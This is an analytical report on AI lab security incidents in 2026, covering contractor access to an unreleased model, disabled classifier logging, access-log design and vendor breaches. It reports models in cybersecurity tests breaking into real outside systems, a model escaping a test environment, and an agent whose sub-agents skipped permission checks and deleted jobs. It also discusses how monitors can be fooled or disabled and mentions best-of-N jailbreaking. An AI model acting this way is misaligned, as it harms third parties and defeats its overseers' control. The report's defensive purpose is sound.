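A few contractors at data-labelling vendors, which hire people to write and rate training examples, exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 2026). Anthropic learned of the incident in April. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, dated 14 August, places the flaw in a data collection platform and says the access ran through the vendor environment,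 separately from the API that ordinary customers use.

The path was open for several weeks, and outsiders could use it to reach Mythos Preview for about two of them. The model ran without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. After an outside tip, Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes and closed the path the same day.

Anthropic responded quickly, taking ninety minutes from when it learned of the problem. But the contractors could reach the model for two weeks, and more than 99.5 per cent of that time passed before anyone told Anthropic.

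| | Bloomberg's source, April | Anthropic's Risk Report, August |
|---|---|---|
| People | A handful of Discord users, one of them a contractor who evaluated models | A few contractors at data-labelling vendors |
| Means | The contractor's existing permission and a guess at the model's location | A platform flaw that yielded an API key |
| Duration | From 7 April until at least the time of the report | Several weeks, about two of them with Mythos Preview in reach |
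| Other models | Many unreleased ones | Models outside the contractors' assigned work |
| Use | Simple websites, no cybersecurity requests | Conversations without biological classifiers |
| End | The group still had access when Bloomberg reported | Containment within 90 minutes of an outside tip |

### One event or two

Anthropic does not appear to have said publicly whether these were the same people. The two summaries above don't mention the Discord group in connection with the contractors, and neither does *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a section-by-section commentary.

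The two accounts probably describe one event. The group says it got in on 7 April, exactly two weeks before Bloomberg published on 21 April. Bloomberg presumably asked Anthropic for comment shortly before publishing, and that request could have been the outside tip. Both accounts involve contractors, a vendor's environment and several models. The two methods are also compatible, since the group could have obtained a working key through the platform flaw and guessed the name of a model to use it on.

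Some details fit less well. Bloomberg's source described a permission that came with the job, while Anthropic described a flaw that contractors exploited. The source had a reason to leave out the flaw, since exploiting one sounds more like a crime. "Evaluating" and "data labelling" may both mean rating a model's answers, but Bloomberg described one contractor with access, and Anthropic described several, at more than one vendor. And if Bloomberg's enquiry was the tip, the group should have lost access at about the time the story came out, but two days later Quiroz-Gutierrez still repeated Bloomberg's statement that the group had access.

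It would be worse if these were separate events, because two groups would have reached the same closely held model in the same month, and Anthropic would have explained only one of the cases.

Nobody has named the vendor or the person who sent the tip, or said how many people used the model or whether anyone else got the key. It is also unclear what the group guessed. The Next Web writes that it was a web address, but Bloomberg's phrase "online location" could equally mean the model's name within a request to an address the contractor already knew.

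The evidence about harm is mildly reassuring. According to thezvi, Anthropic reviewed the logs of the contractors' conversations and judged the risk low. Thezvi worries less about weapons than about distillation, or training another model on Mythos Preview's answers. In September, Anthropic (2026) published case studies of malicious use of its models between December 2025 and August 2026, and none involved Mythos. But the case studies could include only misuse that Anthropic knew about, and it learned of this access only through a tip.

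Lindner told Fortune that if a random Discord forum had got in, "it's already been breached by China". No public evidence supports that. The forum had a member who already worked for one of Anthropic's contractors, an advantage most outsiders lack. But a foreign intelligence agency could also recruit such a person, and it would be less likely to reveal its access to a reporter.

### Why a hidden address is weak protection

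In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published a set of requirements for military ciphers. One of them, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Many people have to know how a system works, and changing it is slow, whereas a key is short, few people need it, and its owner can replace it in minutes.

Defenders should assume that attackers know a model's address. Partners' programmers write it into their code, and some of that code becomes public. Laboratories name their models by a regular pattern so that customers can find them. Names also leak by accident. Nolan recalls that in 2018 the names of new iPhones appeared in a public file on Apple's website hours before their launch.

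Such a name gives little protection. Suppose a laboratory builds each model's name from one of 5 family names, one of 10 version numbers and one of 60 dates. There are then 5 × 10 × 60 = 3,000 possible names. That is log₂ 3,000, or about 11.6 bits, where each bit doubles the number of possibilities. By comparison, a random 128-bit API key has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38.

Each leaked fact shortens the list of names further. The last column is calculated at one guess a minute, which is slow enough to look like ordinary use.

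| What the guesser knows | Possible names | Bits | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the pattern | 3,000 | 11.6 | 50 hours |
| The pattern and the family name | 600 | 9.2 | 10 hours |
| Also the week of the date | 70 | 6.1 | 70 minutes |
| Also the version number | 7 | 2.8 | 7 minutes |
| Nothing about a random 128-bit token | 3.4 × 10^38 | 128 | About 6 × 10^32 years |

The March leak revealed a family name, and the launch on 7 April revealed the full name and a likely date. The group reportedly got in on launch day, when the name was already public, so the March leak may only have given it time to prepare.

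A laboratory can make model names harder to guess by limiting wrong guesses and raising an alarm when an account repeatedly requests models that do not exist. This takes little work and would catch a clumsy guesser, but someone who succeeds on the third attempt looks like a customer who mistyped the name. The server can also send the same refusal for a forbidden model as for a nonexistent one, so that a guesser without access cannot tell whether a name is correct. Customers who misspell a model's name would then get less help correcting it.

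Adding a random string to the address would prevent guessing. But every partner would need the same string, so it would amount to one password shared by about 50 organisations. If it leaked, the laboratory could not tell who had leaked it and would have to give everyone a new one. API keys work better because each account has its own.

### A check for each account and each model

Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that the breach "just required a contractor, a URL pattern and a Day-One guess". He concluded that access controls are a policy, not an architecture, and that policies fail. This seems too pessimistic, because a server can enforce an access rule on every request without relying on anyone to remember it.

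The server checks for a record that gives the account behind the key access to the requested model, and rejects the request if there is none. When the laboratory adds a new model, no such records exist yet, so the server rejects every request for it, even from an outsider who guessed the name correctly, until someone grants access.

Refusing access by default also takes less record-keeping than permitting it by default. Suppose a laboratory has 2,000 accounts and 20 models, and each account needs access to two models. Of the 40,000 combinations of account and model, 4,000 should be allowed. Staff only have to record those 4,000 if access is refused by default, but if it is permitted by default, they have to remember to block the other 36,000, plus up to 2,000 more for each new restricted model.

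Giving a partner too much access can also go unnoticed for weeks because nobody complains about it, whereas a partner who lacks access on launch day complains within the hour.

A common failure of this scheme involves groups of accounts. An engineer might create a group called "preview testers" in January so that some contractors can rate one unreleased model. In April, to save time, a colleague might give the same group access to a much more dangerous model without anyone considering whether each contractor should have it. A mistake of this kind would explain the Discord group's claim to have many unreleased models, but Anthropic has not said how it arranged its permissions.

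Groups are hard to avoid as a programme grows. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new organisations on top of the original 50 or so. In October, Anthropic introduced three tiers of access for security professionals and said that each would include its most capable models and "new models moving forward". This spares a vetted security team from applying again at every release, but someone has to remember to check whether each new model is too dangerous for the people already in the tier. A grant that names one model and expires after a few months forces that check, but it adds paperwork and interrupts some work.

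The check has to work on every platform that offers the model, including those used by contractors as well as customers. Before a launch and after every change to the settings, a laboratory can test this automatically by requesting each restricted model with keys that should fail. The test takes minutes.

Whether a check on accounts alone would have stopped the April access depends on whose key the contractors used. If they used their own keys, issued for other models, the check would have rejected their requests. If they used a key belonging to the data collection platform, and the platform was entitled to use Mythos Preview because other contractors were rating it, the check would have accepted them. To prevent this, the platform has to use a separate key for each project or identify the contractor in each request to the server. Anthropic says the contractors used models outside their assigned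 work, so at that point no check was comparing requests with assignments.

### Keeping vendors apart from unreleased models

The Next Web called the incident "a vendor security failure as much as a model governance failure". The vendor may well have been at fault for the platform flaw. But a data-labeling vendor does not normally decide which unreleased models its platform can access, so someone at Anthropic presumably set up that access or failed to prevent it.

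A laboratory can compartmentalise the use of its models by giving vendors separate accounts and servers that offer only the models they are working on. This environment has no network route to anything else, so the unreleased models remain out of reach even if someone steals a key there or an engineer misconfigures a permission.

Complete separation is impractical because a laboratory needs people to rate a new model before its release. It can have named contractors do that work on managed devices in a second, smaller environment, and limit everyone else to public models. The laboratory then has to maintain two systems, and it gets ratings more slowly because it has fewer raters. For a model it considers too dangerous to sell, the delay seems worth accepting.

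Anthropic had planned something similar for its own staff. Its October 2024 plan mentions several clearance levels and a specific set of permissions for each role to govern employees' access to sensitive material such as training techniques. For outside partners who needed looser safeguards, the plan called for vetting their trustworthiness and what they wanted to do. A labelling contractor with access to Mythos Preview fits neither description well, because contractors do internal work without being employees.

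### Data centres that anyone can find

Models also run in physical locations, which are even harder to hide. A large AI data centre covers many hectares and needs rows of cooling equipment, a substation and backup generators, all visible in commercial satellite images. Companies must also apply for building permits and, in many places, air-pollution permits for their generators. The research institute Epoch AI uses such images and documents to estimate the size of the largest sites.

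Suppose a permit lists 100 generators of 3 megawatts each, for a total of 300 megawatts. If the owner keeps a sixth of them in reserve, the site uses about 250 megawatts. If each AI chip, with its share of the cooling and networking, takes 2 kilowatts, the site has room for roughly 125,000 chips. Monthly images also show when construction will finish. A rival or foreign government can use this information to estimate how much computing power a laboratory will soon have.

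None of this helps anyone use a restricted model over the internet. A request goes to the same endpoint whichever building handles it, so the Discord group did not need to know where Anthropic's computers were. Satellite images also do not show which model runs in which hall. Mythos Preview was available through three other companies' clouds, whose data centres serve many customers.

Knowing a site's location is more useful to an attacker who wants to steal the weights or shut the site down. A spy agency can work out which guards, electricians and cooling engineers to approach, and where to intercept equipment on its way to the site. A saboteur can work out which power line to cut. A building that serves a single laboratory is a better target than a shared one. The draft standard for SL5 would make the location more useful to attackers by confining each weight enclave to one building.

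Kerckhoffs's principle also applies here, so the defender should assume that the enemy knows where the machines are. Guards, vetted maintenance staff and encrypted storage protect a building even when everyone knows its location. Confidential computing adds limited protection against anyone who reaches the machines. These measures are expensive, and they slow every repair.

Some details are still worth keeping secret, such as floor plans, delivery schedules and which halls hold each customer's machines. Authorities can let a company file these confidentially. Sealing whole permits would do more harm than good, because people who live near a data centre rely on them to learn about its noise, water use and exhaust fumes, and satellites would photograph the site anyway.

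## Contractor platforms and missing access logs (May 2025 to August 2026)

Laboratories use human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers for training. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report described the contractors' stolen API key and also disclosed an older, much larger failure on these platforms. For eleven months, tens of thousands of contractors had used Anthropic's models without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons, and Anthropic had kept no record of the requests those classifiers would have caught.

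### Eleven months without biological classifiers

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections when it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The Next Web reports that the biological classifiers did not run on any traffic from the human feedback platforms from then until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access in that period and generated around 133 million exchanges.

The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models, whereas a contractor who only compares prepared answers has little chance to ask for anything dangerous. Outside vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic concedes that many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less capable attackers it plans for. It adds in a footnote that such an attacker could probably have got a job at a vendor. A job in red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses) would have been enough.

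Anthropic says it vets other users by hand before it lets them use a model without these classifiers. The contractors got the same access through a setting Anthropic had meant only for internal use.

### One setting, two effects

When a blocking classifier finds a dangerous request, it normally stops the answer and leaves a record so that somebody can investigate the account. The internal-use setting turned off both functions. Anthropic said the traffic in question "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms".

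Turning off the blocking can be justified, because a contractor who is teaching a model to refuse questions about pathogens has to ask some and cannot rate a blocked answer. But this does not justify going without records, since Anthropic could have run the classifiers and logged their results without blocking any answers. That would have taken some computing, and reviewers would have had to dismiss alerts from deliberate tests.

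A log that someone has switched off looks the same as a log with no events to record. A laboratory can tell them apart with a daily test. A program sends a harmless request that always triggers the classifier, then raises an alarm if no record appears. Monitoring the number of records can also reveal a disabled log. When Anthropic later searched the old conversations, it found 1,197 that looked high-risk, or about 25 a week. Flags cluster around testing exercises, so one empty week might mean little, but eleven empty months on platforms that hosted deliberate attacks should have looked odd.

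### The search through old conversations

Anthropic still had the conversations, so it could investigate. It used its model Claude Sonnet 5 to check everything people had typed during the affected period for harmful biological content. Of the 1,197 transcripts it marked as high-risk, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure. Another 378 came from red-teaming, leaving 62 from other sources.

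Staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations that could have served good or harmful ends, but no clear misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap made an attack more likely, partly because most of the conversations were short. It argues that real help with a weapon takes repeated sessions over weeks. thezvi agrees that long use is riskier but objects that a single conversation could get someone past the one step they are stuck on.

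The review is weakest on the red-teaming transcripts. Anthropic thought an attacker could have got a red-teaming job as cover, yet staff read only 30 of the 378 transcripts. If 34 of the 378 had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about one time in twenty. Reading the other 348 would take one person eleven working days, at fifteen minutes each. Even that might not reveal which were misuse, because a real attempt to learn about pathogens looks much like a simulated one. Checking whether each contractor's assignment called for biology that day would help more.

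The review also relied on Sonnet 5 to detect danger in the human's messages. Someone who asked innocent-sounding questions and received revealing answers could have escaped detection, and no person would have read a transcript the model did not flag.

### The corrected February rating

The gap was still open when Anthropic published its February Risk Report. In that report, Anthropic assessed the risk of its models contributing to a catastrophe through known kinds of chemical or biological weapons as very low. Anthropic now says this assessment "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it has raised the rating to low.

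Thezvi doubts that any strict definition separates very low from low, so the new rating gives little idea of how large the error was. The omission is more informative, because Anthropic had judged its safeguards without counting 50,000 people to whom they did not apply, and it now sees "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". An inventory of every route to a model, with the safeguards that run on each, would make such omissions easier to spot. Keeping it up to date is tedious, and a new internal tool can quickly make it wrong.

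An external reviewer might also have asked about the missing platforms. In April 2026 Anthropic authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of its directors, to request external reviews of Risk Reports. The trust did not request one for the August report.

### What an access log should contain

A log for a restricted model needs enough detail to show whether each use was authorized and to help investigate any use that was not.

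| Entry | What a reader can check with it |
|---|---|
| Account and API key | Whether this account may use this model |
| Person and project behind a shared key | Whether the use was part of an assignment |
| Model requested, including refused requests | Whether somebody is guessing names |
| Time, network address and device | Whether a key has turned up somewhere new |
| Safeguards in force | Which traffic is exempt from classifiers |
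| Classifier results | Which conversations deserve a closer look |
| Reference to the stored conversation | What the person asked and received |

Access log entries take little space. At 500 bytes per entry, a million requests a day produce half a gigabyte, or about 180 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary laptop. The conversations are larger and far more private, so a laboratory should store them separately. It can then keep the log entries for years even if it has to delete the conversations within weeks.

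An Anthropic employee whose AI use the company was not logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started further agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, people learned about the agents only because of the deletion. Anthropic believes the agent that deleted the jobs meant to delete only its own, but has no record to confirm this.

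### Who reads the log and who can change it

Software has to scan most of a large log, and people review what it flags. Those people need supervision too, since they can open other companies' conversations. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) describes one arrangement, in which no employee can read a customer's stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag, and the system records each access in a second log that the reviewers cannot alter or suppress.

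People should not control the logs that record their own actions, so the server should immediately send each entry to a separate system with different administrators. That system can accept new entries but refuse edits. It can also store in each entry a checksum of the previous one, so that the checksums no longer match if anyone removes or alters an entry.

These protections are useless if a setting stops the server from creating log entries, as the internal-use setting did for flagged traffic. Any change to logging should therefore be logged and require a second person's approval. The laboratory must also decide whether the server should keep answering when logging fails. Refusing to answer would interrupt everyone's work, but that seems acceptable for a model that only a few hundred organisations use.

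AI agents may also interfere with the log. Anthropic admits that there are simple ways to disable its monitoring of internal agents, and describes them only in an unredacted version of its report. A staff member of METR, which evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

### Thirty days of conversations

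Until June 2026, many business customers used Anthropic's models under zero data retention, meaning the company discarded each request and answer after analysing them. On 9 June Anthropic withdrew this option for its most capable models and began keeping conversations for 30 days. The rule covers Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners can use, and Claude Fable 5, a generally available version of the same model with more safeguards.

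Anthropic's reason is that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for instance, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question, hoping that one will work. In another kind of attack, thieves use a customer's key to attack that customer. Anthropic says it has seen such attacks and caught several only by comparing many requests over time.

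Customers in regulated industries generally accepted the security argument, but the rule still caused them problems. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that a company must notify its own customers and update contracts when it adds another holder of its data. Some firms also handle legal material or drug-safety reports that only certain people may see. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5, and that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, would not run its verified tests on the model because doing so would have exposed its private questions. Anthropic can also keep content it flags on its servers for up to two years.

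Stored conversations can leak, and courts can demand them. In a copyright case brought by The New York Times, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted. Storing conversations is riskier for a model that searches for software flaws, because a partner's conversations may describe unfixed flaws. Someone who stole them could learn much of what the restriction was meant to keep from attackers, even without access to the model.

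Anthropic responded on 1 September by announcing a scheme that lets customers keep the conversations in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software still scans the conversations, but any alert goes to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything. The scheme reached public beta in November, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026). Eligible customers can meanwhile use zero retention again, but *Covered Models* (Anthropic, 2026) limits this to the Fable models and excludes the restricted Mythos models.

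Customers pay for the storage and have to employ people to deal with the alerts. A partner bank's security team knows its analysts and can tell a strange request from a new project, which helps it detect misuse by the bank's own staff. But the bank has less reason than Anthropic to report an embarrassing leak, and a dishonest member of the security team could close the alert. Encryption protects the conversations less than customers might assume, because Anthropic's software has to decrypt them to scan them, wherever they are stored.

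Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic has never argued for a period of 30 days in particular. Anthropic also has not said how long a period of traffic the new scanning covers, so customers cannot judge how far apart an attacker would have to space requests to avoid detection.

If Anthropic had deleted the contractors' conversations after 30 days, only about 12 million of the 133 million exchanges would have remained when the contractor gap ended. Most of the privacy objections to keeping conversations longer do not apply to contractors, whose conversations are paid work for Anthropic and rarely contain a customer's secrets. A laboratory can reasonably keep these conversations for a year or more.

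### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a laboratory receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are illicit, and its software flags 99 per cent of the illicit requests and 0.1 per cent of the others. Each day the software raises 99 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones (0.1 per cent of 999,900), so only about 9 per cent of its alerts are correct.

Reading every alert at five minutes each takes about 92 hours a day, which is full-time work for a dozen people. They would find nothing wrong in ten out of eleven alerts.

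The laboratory can add a second filter to reduce false alarms, but it will then miss more illicit requests. Anthropic uses such a filter to monitor its internal AI agents, and people read about 50 cases a week. According to thezvi, the filter reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the true ones. If a filter in the example cut false alarms by that much and lost half the real alerts, about 5 false alerts and 50 real ones would remain each day. Nine in ten alerts would be real, but half of the illicit requests would go unnoticed.

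This is tolerable if the misses are random. Someone who makes ten illicit requests, each with an even chance of slipping through, has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of escaping detection. But if the filter always misses the same kind of request, anyone who makes only that kind will never trigger an alert. Thezvi worries about this because an attacker could learn which kind it misses.

Checking only a sample of the traffic also saves work, but it misses more bad requests. Anthropic monitors 0.2 per cent of some internal traffic in which models use tools. At that rate, someone who makes ten bad requests has a 2 per cent chance of having any of them examined. The cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misbehaving models all occurred in traffic sampled at this rate, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*.

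### A short list of permitted accounts

The example above assumes a public model, where anyone may send a request and the software has to infer intent from its contents. A restricted model allows a simpler test. If 200 accounts have permission to use it, a request from any other account is a violation, whatever its subject. A program can check every log entry against the list of permitted accounts without reading any conversations.

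False alarms would come mainly from clerical delays, such as when a new partner is approved but not yet on the list. There might be a few a week, and one phone call would settle each. Fake model weights work on the same principle, since nobody has a legitimate reason to open them.

The list has to come from the people who approve partners, not from the server's settings. Suppose an engineer mistakenly gives a group of 60 contractors access to the restricted model. Comparing the log with the server's settings would find nothing wrong, because the server now permits all 260 accounts. Comparing the log with the approved list would flag each contractor at the first request. Keeping two lists is extra work, and staff will be tempted to generate one from the other, which would remove the independent check.

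### Why outsiders noticed first

When the outside tip about Mythos Preview arrived, Anthropic could review the contractors' conversations and quickly cut off their access, so the evidence was probably easy to find once somebody looked.

Nobody looked, most likely because the requests resembled permitted ones. If the API key belonged to the data collection platform, the requests would have passed even a check against an approved list. If the contractors were members of the Discord group, their simple websites would not have triggered a filter for dangerous content either.

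A log that named the person and project behind each request would have been more likely to reveal unauthorised use, but only if Anthropic could compare it with the vendors' lists of assignments. Vendors may resist sharing those lists because they reveal how a vendor organises its staff. A contractor who has broken into the platform might also be able to falsify the name in the log. Separate keys that Anthropic itself issues for each project are harder to fake.

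### What a log cannot show

An access log records which credential was used, so an investigator has to infer who used it. If an analyst at a partner company lends a friend an API key, the friend's requests appear under the analyst's name.

Usage patterns sometimes reveal a borrowed key. A key used in London and Singapore within the same hour has probably been copied, and so has one whose traffic doubles while its owner is on holiday. Both signs can also have innocent causes, such as a company network that routes traffic through another country. A borrower who connects through the owner's office network and works the owner's hours produces neither sign.

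Laboratories can make credentials harder to lend by tying each one to a security chip in a single computer, so that nobody can copy it to another. This is inconvenient for partners whose programs run on many short-lived cloud machines, and an analyst can still hand a friend the laptop, or type in the friend's questions and pass on the answers. In the second case, the log would correctly show an approved person at an approved computer, and only the subject of the questions could hint at the misuse. That clue is weak for Mythos Preview, because its partners had permission to look for flaws in software. A request to find a way into a particular program stands out only if the partner neither makes nor uses that program.

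## Outside testers, hosting companies and security terms for vendors (July to November 2026)

Companies that test AI models for dangerous abilities often receive them earlier, and with fewer safeguards, than ordinary customers. A laboratory wants the results before it decides whether to release a model or restrict it, so testers need unreleased versions. They also need the blocking classifiers switched off. If a classifier stopped every request to write an attack, the laboratory would learn little about what the model could do for someone who stole its weights.

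According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), models in the company's cybersecurity tests keep their safety training but run without the classifiers and monitoring that protect its public models. Anthropic considers this safe only if the test environment contains the model. It often works with outside companies that build these environments, because they offer more varied exercises than it could create alone and an independent view of the results. Containing an unreleased model may therefore depend on an engineer whom Anthropic neither employs nor supervises.

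### Irregular and the open internet connection

Irregular, one of these companies, built exercises in which a model had to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But the machines could reach the internet, and the models broke into the real systems of outside organisations while looking for the hidden text. Anthropic blames the internet access on a misunderstanding with Irregular and a faulty configuration that neither company had noticed.

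On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and got into Hugging Face's systems. Two days later Anthropic stopped all cybersecurity tests and began checking its records for anything similar. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found that six of them, from three incidents, had ended in a break-in. It informed Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

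Until then, Anthropic had watched some high-risk tests live but had generally run automated checks on only a sample of transcripts afterwards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A random sample of 1,000 of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 4 per cent chance of including any of the six. A 50 per cent chance would have required a sample of about 15,400.

Anthropic later reported that the automated search in its July review had also missed a set of transcripts from machines with internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering files for the evaluator METR, which was to investigate the incidents, and found a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those and found no other case as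 serious. The same partner had built the exercises in all four incidents. The open connection was discovered about six months after the January break-in.

Anthropic's own machines were better protected. In the spring, the company had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. It admits that this effort missed "third-party evaluations above all".

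The missing check takes seconds. Before each exercise, a program on the test machine tries to open several outside addresses, and the exercise starts only if every attempt fails. When two companies share responsibility for an environment, each can assume the other has run the check, so their contract should name the company that runs it and keeps the results.

### How a hosting company's credentials opened its customers' data

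Hosting companies create a different risk, because their customers give them keys and data. Fireworks AI, which runs open-weight models that anyone may download, had more than 10,000 customers, according to Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026). It probably hosted no restricted models, but a company that did would hold the same kind of credentials.

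On 6 October 2026 Fireworks discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) recounts that the intruder read the settings of customers' evaluation jobs, where some customers had stored API keys. Fireworks said at the time that it had no evidence of access to models or datasets. On 24 October an intruder got in again, through a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines. By 9 November Fireworks had found that the stolen data included billing details and, for a limited number of customers, secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights. Fireworks has not said how the intruder first obtained the credentials.

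Uber, the coding-software company Cursor and the workspace company Notion each traced its own breach to Fireworks. David notes that no one has publicly confirmed that a single intrusion caused all three.

An intruder used Fireworks' valid credentials on 7 October to read driver's licence data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for the vendor. Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* (2026) instead places the data in Uber's account with Fireworks. The difference matters because Uber could have set its own limits and alarms in an environment it controlled. Stan (2026) reported in *Uber driver licence data stolen via Fireworks AI* that early state filings listed nearly 7,900 people. Two days later, Lilly (2026) gave a figure of more than 149,000 in *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses*.

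According to David, Uber's alarms never went off. This was probably because the intruder had a genuine login and read data that the login was allowed to read. An alarm for unusually large amounts of data being read might have worked, unless Fireworks normally read the whole collection.

The theft spread much further at Cursor. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* reports that the intruder used a key issued to Fireworks to copy records of coding sessions from shared storage. A few of those records contained customers' credentials that nobody had removed. The intruder used these to reach support tools and archived source code, then used a credential from Cursor's internal systems to plant tampered copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in Cursor's extension store on 29 October. The copies stayed there for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received one.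 Programmers at a restricted model's approved partners use tools like this, often on the machines that hold their API keys.

Cursor's monitoring detected the intruder, and Cursor deactivated the key. By then the intruder had taken other credentials from the stolen records, so this was not enough to keep the intruder out.

The stolen Notion data included customers' conversations with its AI assistant. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), fewer than 1 per cent of workspaces were affected, and most of the conversations carried no label showing who wrote them. The text could still be sensitive, and Notion told affected customers to replace any passwords or keys they had pasted in. *Notion Breach Fallout* (Gonzales, 2026) later reported that Notion had found exposed API keys for other companies' services.

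Fireworks attributes the attack to a group that steals access to language models and resells it. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that some victims of this crime have run up bills of more than $100,000 in a day. Such a group could presumably charge more for a model that its buyers cannot get legally.

### What a vendor contract can require

Companies often tighten these contracts after a breach. In November 2025, OpenAI removed the analytics company Mixpanel from its production services after an intrusion there exposed details of API account holders. OpenAI also raised its security requirements for all vendors, according to Free Press Journal's *'Transparency Is Important To Us'* (2025).

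| Requirement | What the contract could provide | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff screening | The vendor checks the background of everyone who can use the model or its data | Slower hiring and more intrusion into private lives |
| Separate accounts | Each person and project has its own login and key | More accounts to create and close |
| Network limits on keys | A key works only from listed addresses | Interrupted work when the addresses change |
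| Minimum data | The customer sends only what the job needs, and the vendor deletes it afterwards | Preparation time and less material for later analysis |
| Audit rights | The customer may inspect the vendor's systems and logs | Staff time, and a risk to other customers' secrets |
| Breach deadline | The vendor warns the customer within a fixed number of hours | Early warnings that prove incomplete or wrong |
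| Subcontractor terms | The vendor names its own suppliers and binds them to the same rules | Fewer suppliers to choose from |
| Tested cut-off | Both companies rehearse ending the vendor's access | Short planned outages |

Staff screening would not have prevented the incident at Irregular, which was a mistake, or the one at Fireworks, where an intruder used stolen credentials. Screening is more useful against contractors like those who gained access to Mythos Preview in April. Separate accounts would have helped more at Fireworks, where internal credentials gave access to several customers' accounts. 杨 reports that Fireworks has since withdrawn excess privileges.

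Cursor has since added network limits across its service providers where possible. These limits fail if a thief works from inside the vendor's machines, as happened at Fireworks on 24 October, because the requests then come from a permitted address.

The records in Cursor's shared storage were mostly from 2025, so deleting them after use would probably have left the intruder little to steal by the autumn of 2026. Removing every password from such records is much harder than deleting them. Fewer than 0.01 per cent of Cursor's customers had API credentials exposed, but those credentials were enough to start the attack chain.

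Deadlines for reporting a breach have to allow for vendors not yet knowing its full extent, so the contract can require a quick warning followed by corrections. Fireworks warned Uber on 9 October, two days after the theft, but told Notion only on 2 November, nine days after the second break-in. The warning to Notion concerned a small set of data that turned out to be synthetic test data. Fireworks warned of possible access to customer data on 6 November and confirmed the full extent on 8 November. A 72-hour deadline would produce more incomplete warnings, but they would still be useful. Notion disconnected from Fireworks by the morning after its first warning, three days before it learned that customer data might be involved.

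Delays add up along a chain of suppliers. If a subcontractor has 72 hours to warn the vendor and the vendor has another 72 to warn the laboratory, the laboratory may wait six days. The subcontractor could warn the laboratory directly, though vendors may not want their suppliers to know who their customers are. A vendor can also keep customers' data off machines it rents for its own research.

To end a vendor's access quickly, a company needs an alternative or must be willing to do without the service. Notion switched off the feature that depended on Fireworks. Cursor moved all its model traffic elsewhere and temporarily disabled more of its own services than the evidence required, which interrupted some customers' work. A company can find out what will break by rehearsing, for example by turning off the vendor's key for an hour.

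A laboratory can cut off an outside tester who has hosted access by closing the tester's account. To cut off a hosting company that holds the weights, the laboratory must also be able to withdraw the decryption keys and check that no copies remain.

### Anthropic's terms for outside testers

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models after the incidents. By 31 August it had resumed them under a set of practices. It asked every organisation testing such models with reduced cyber safeguards to adopt those practices.

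The test machine should have no internet access by default and may connect only to the model's API. The API key stays outside the test environment, so the model cannot take it. Testers confirm this configuration before every evaluation. They should also have the model look for weaknesses in the environment and then try to escape, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sealed environment.

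Testers should make sure each exercise can be solved, because a model that cannot reach its practice target tends to look for another way to finish. The prompt has to list the permitted targets and actions, and it has to forbid internet access rather than say there is none. If somebody leaves a connection open by mistake, the ban still applies, but a statement that there is no access would be false and could mislead the model.

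The tester also runs a live monitor that stops any run that exceeds the limits of the exercise and alerts a person. Anthropic found that its new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour in the incidents. Some of its monitors for checking transcripts afterwards would have missed one case, because the model's written reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A monitor that checks network addresses against a fixed list is unaffected by the model's reasoning, but it will miss misuse of a permitted address.

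These practices would very probably have prevented the Irregular incidents. They require extra computing, staff to supervise escape attempts and time before every evaluation, all of which are harder for a small research group to provide than for a company like Irregular.

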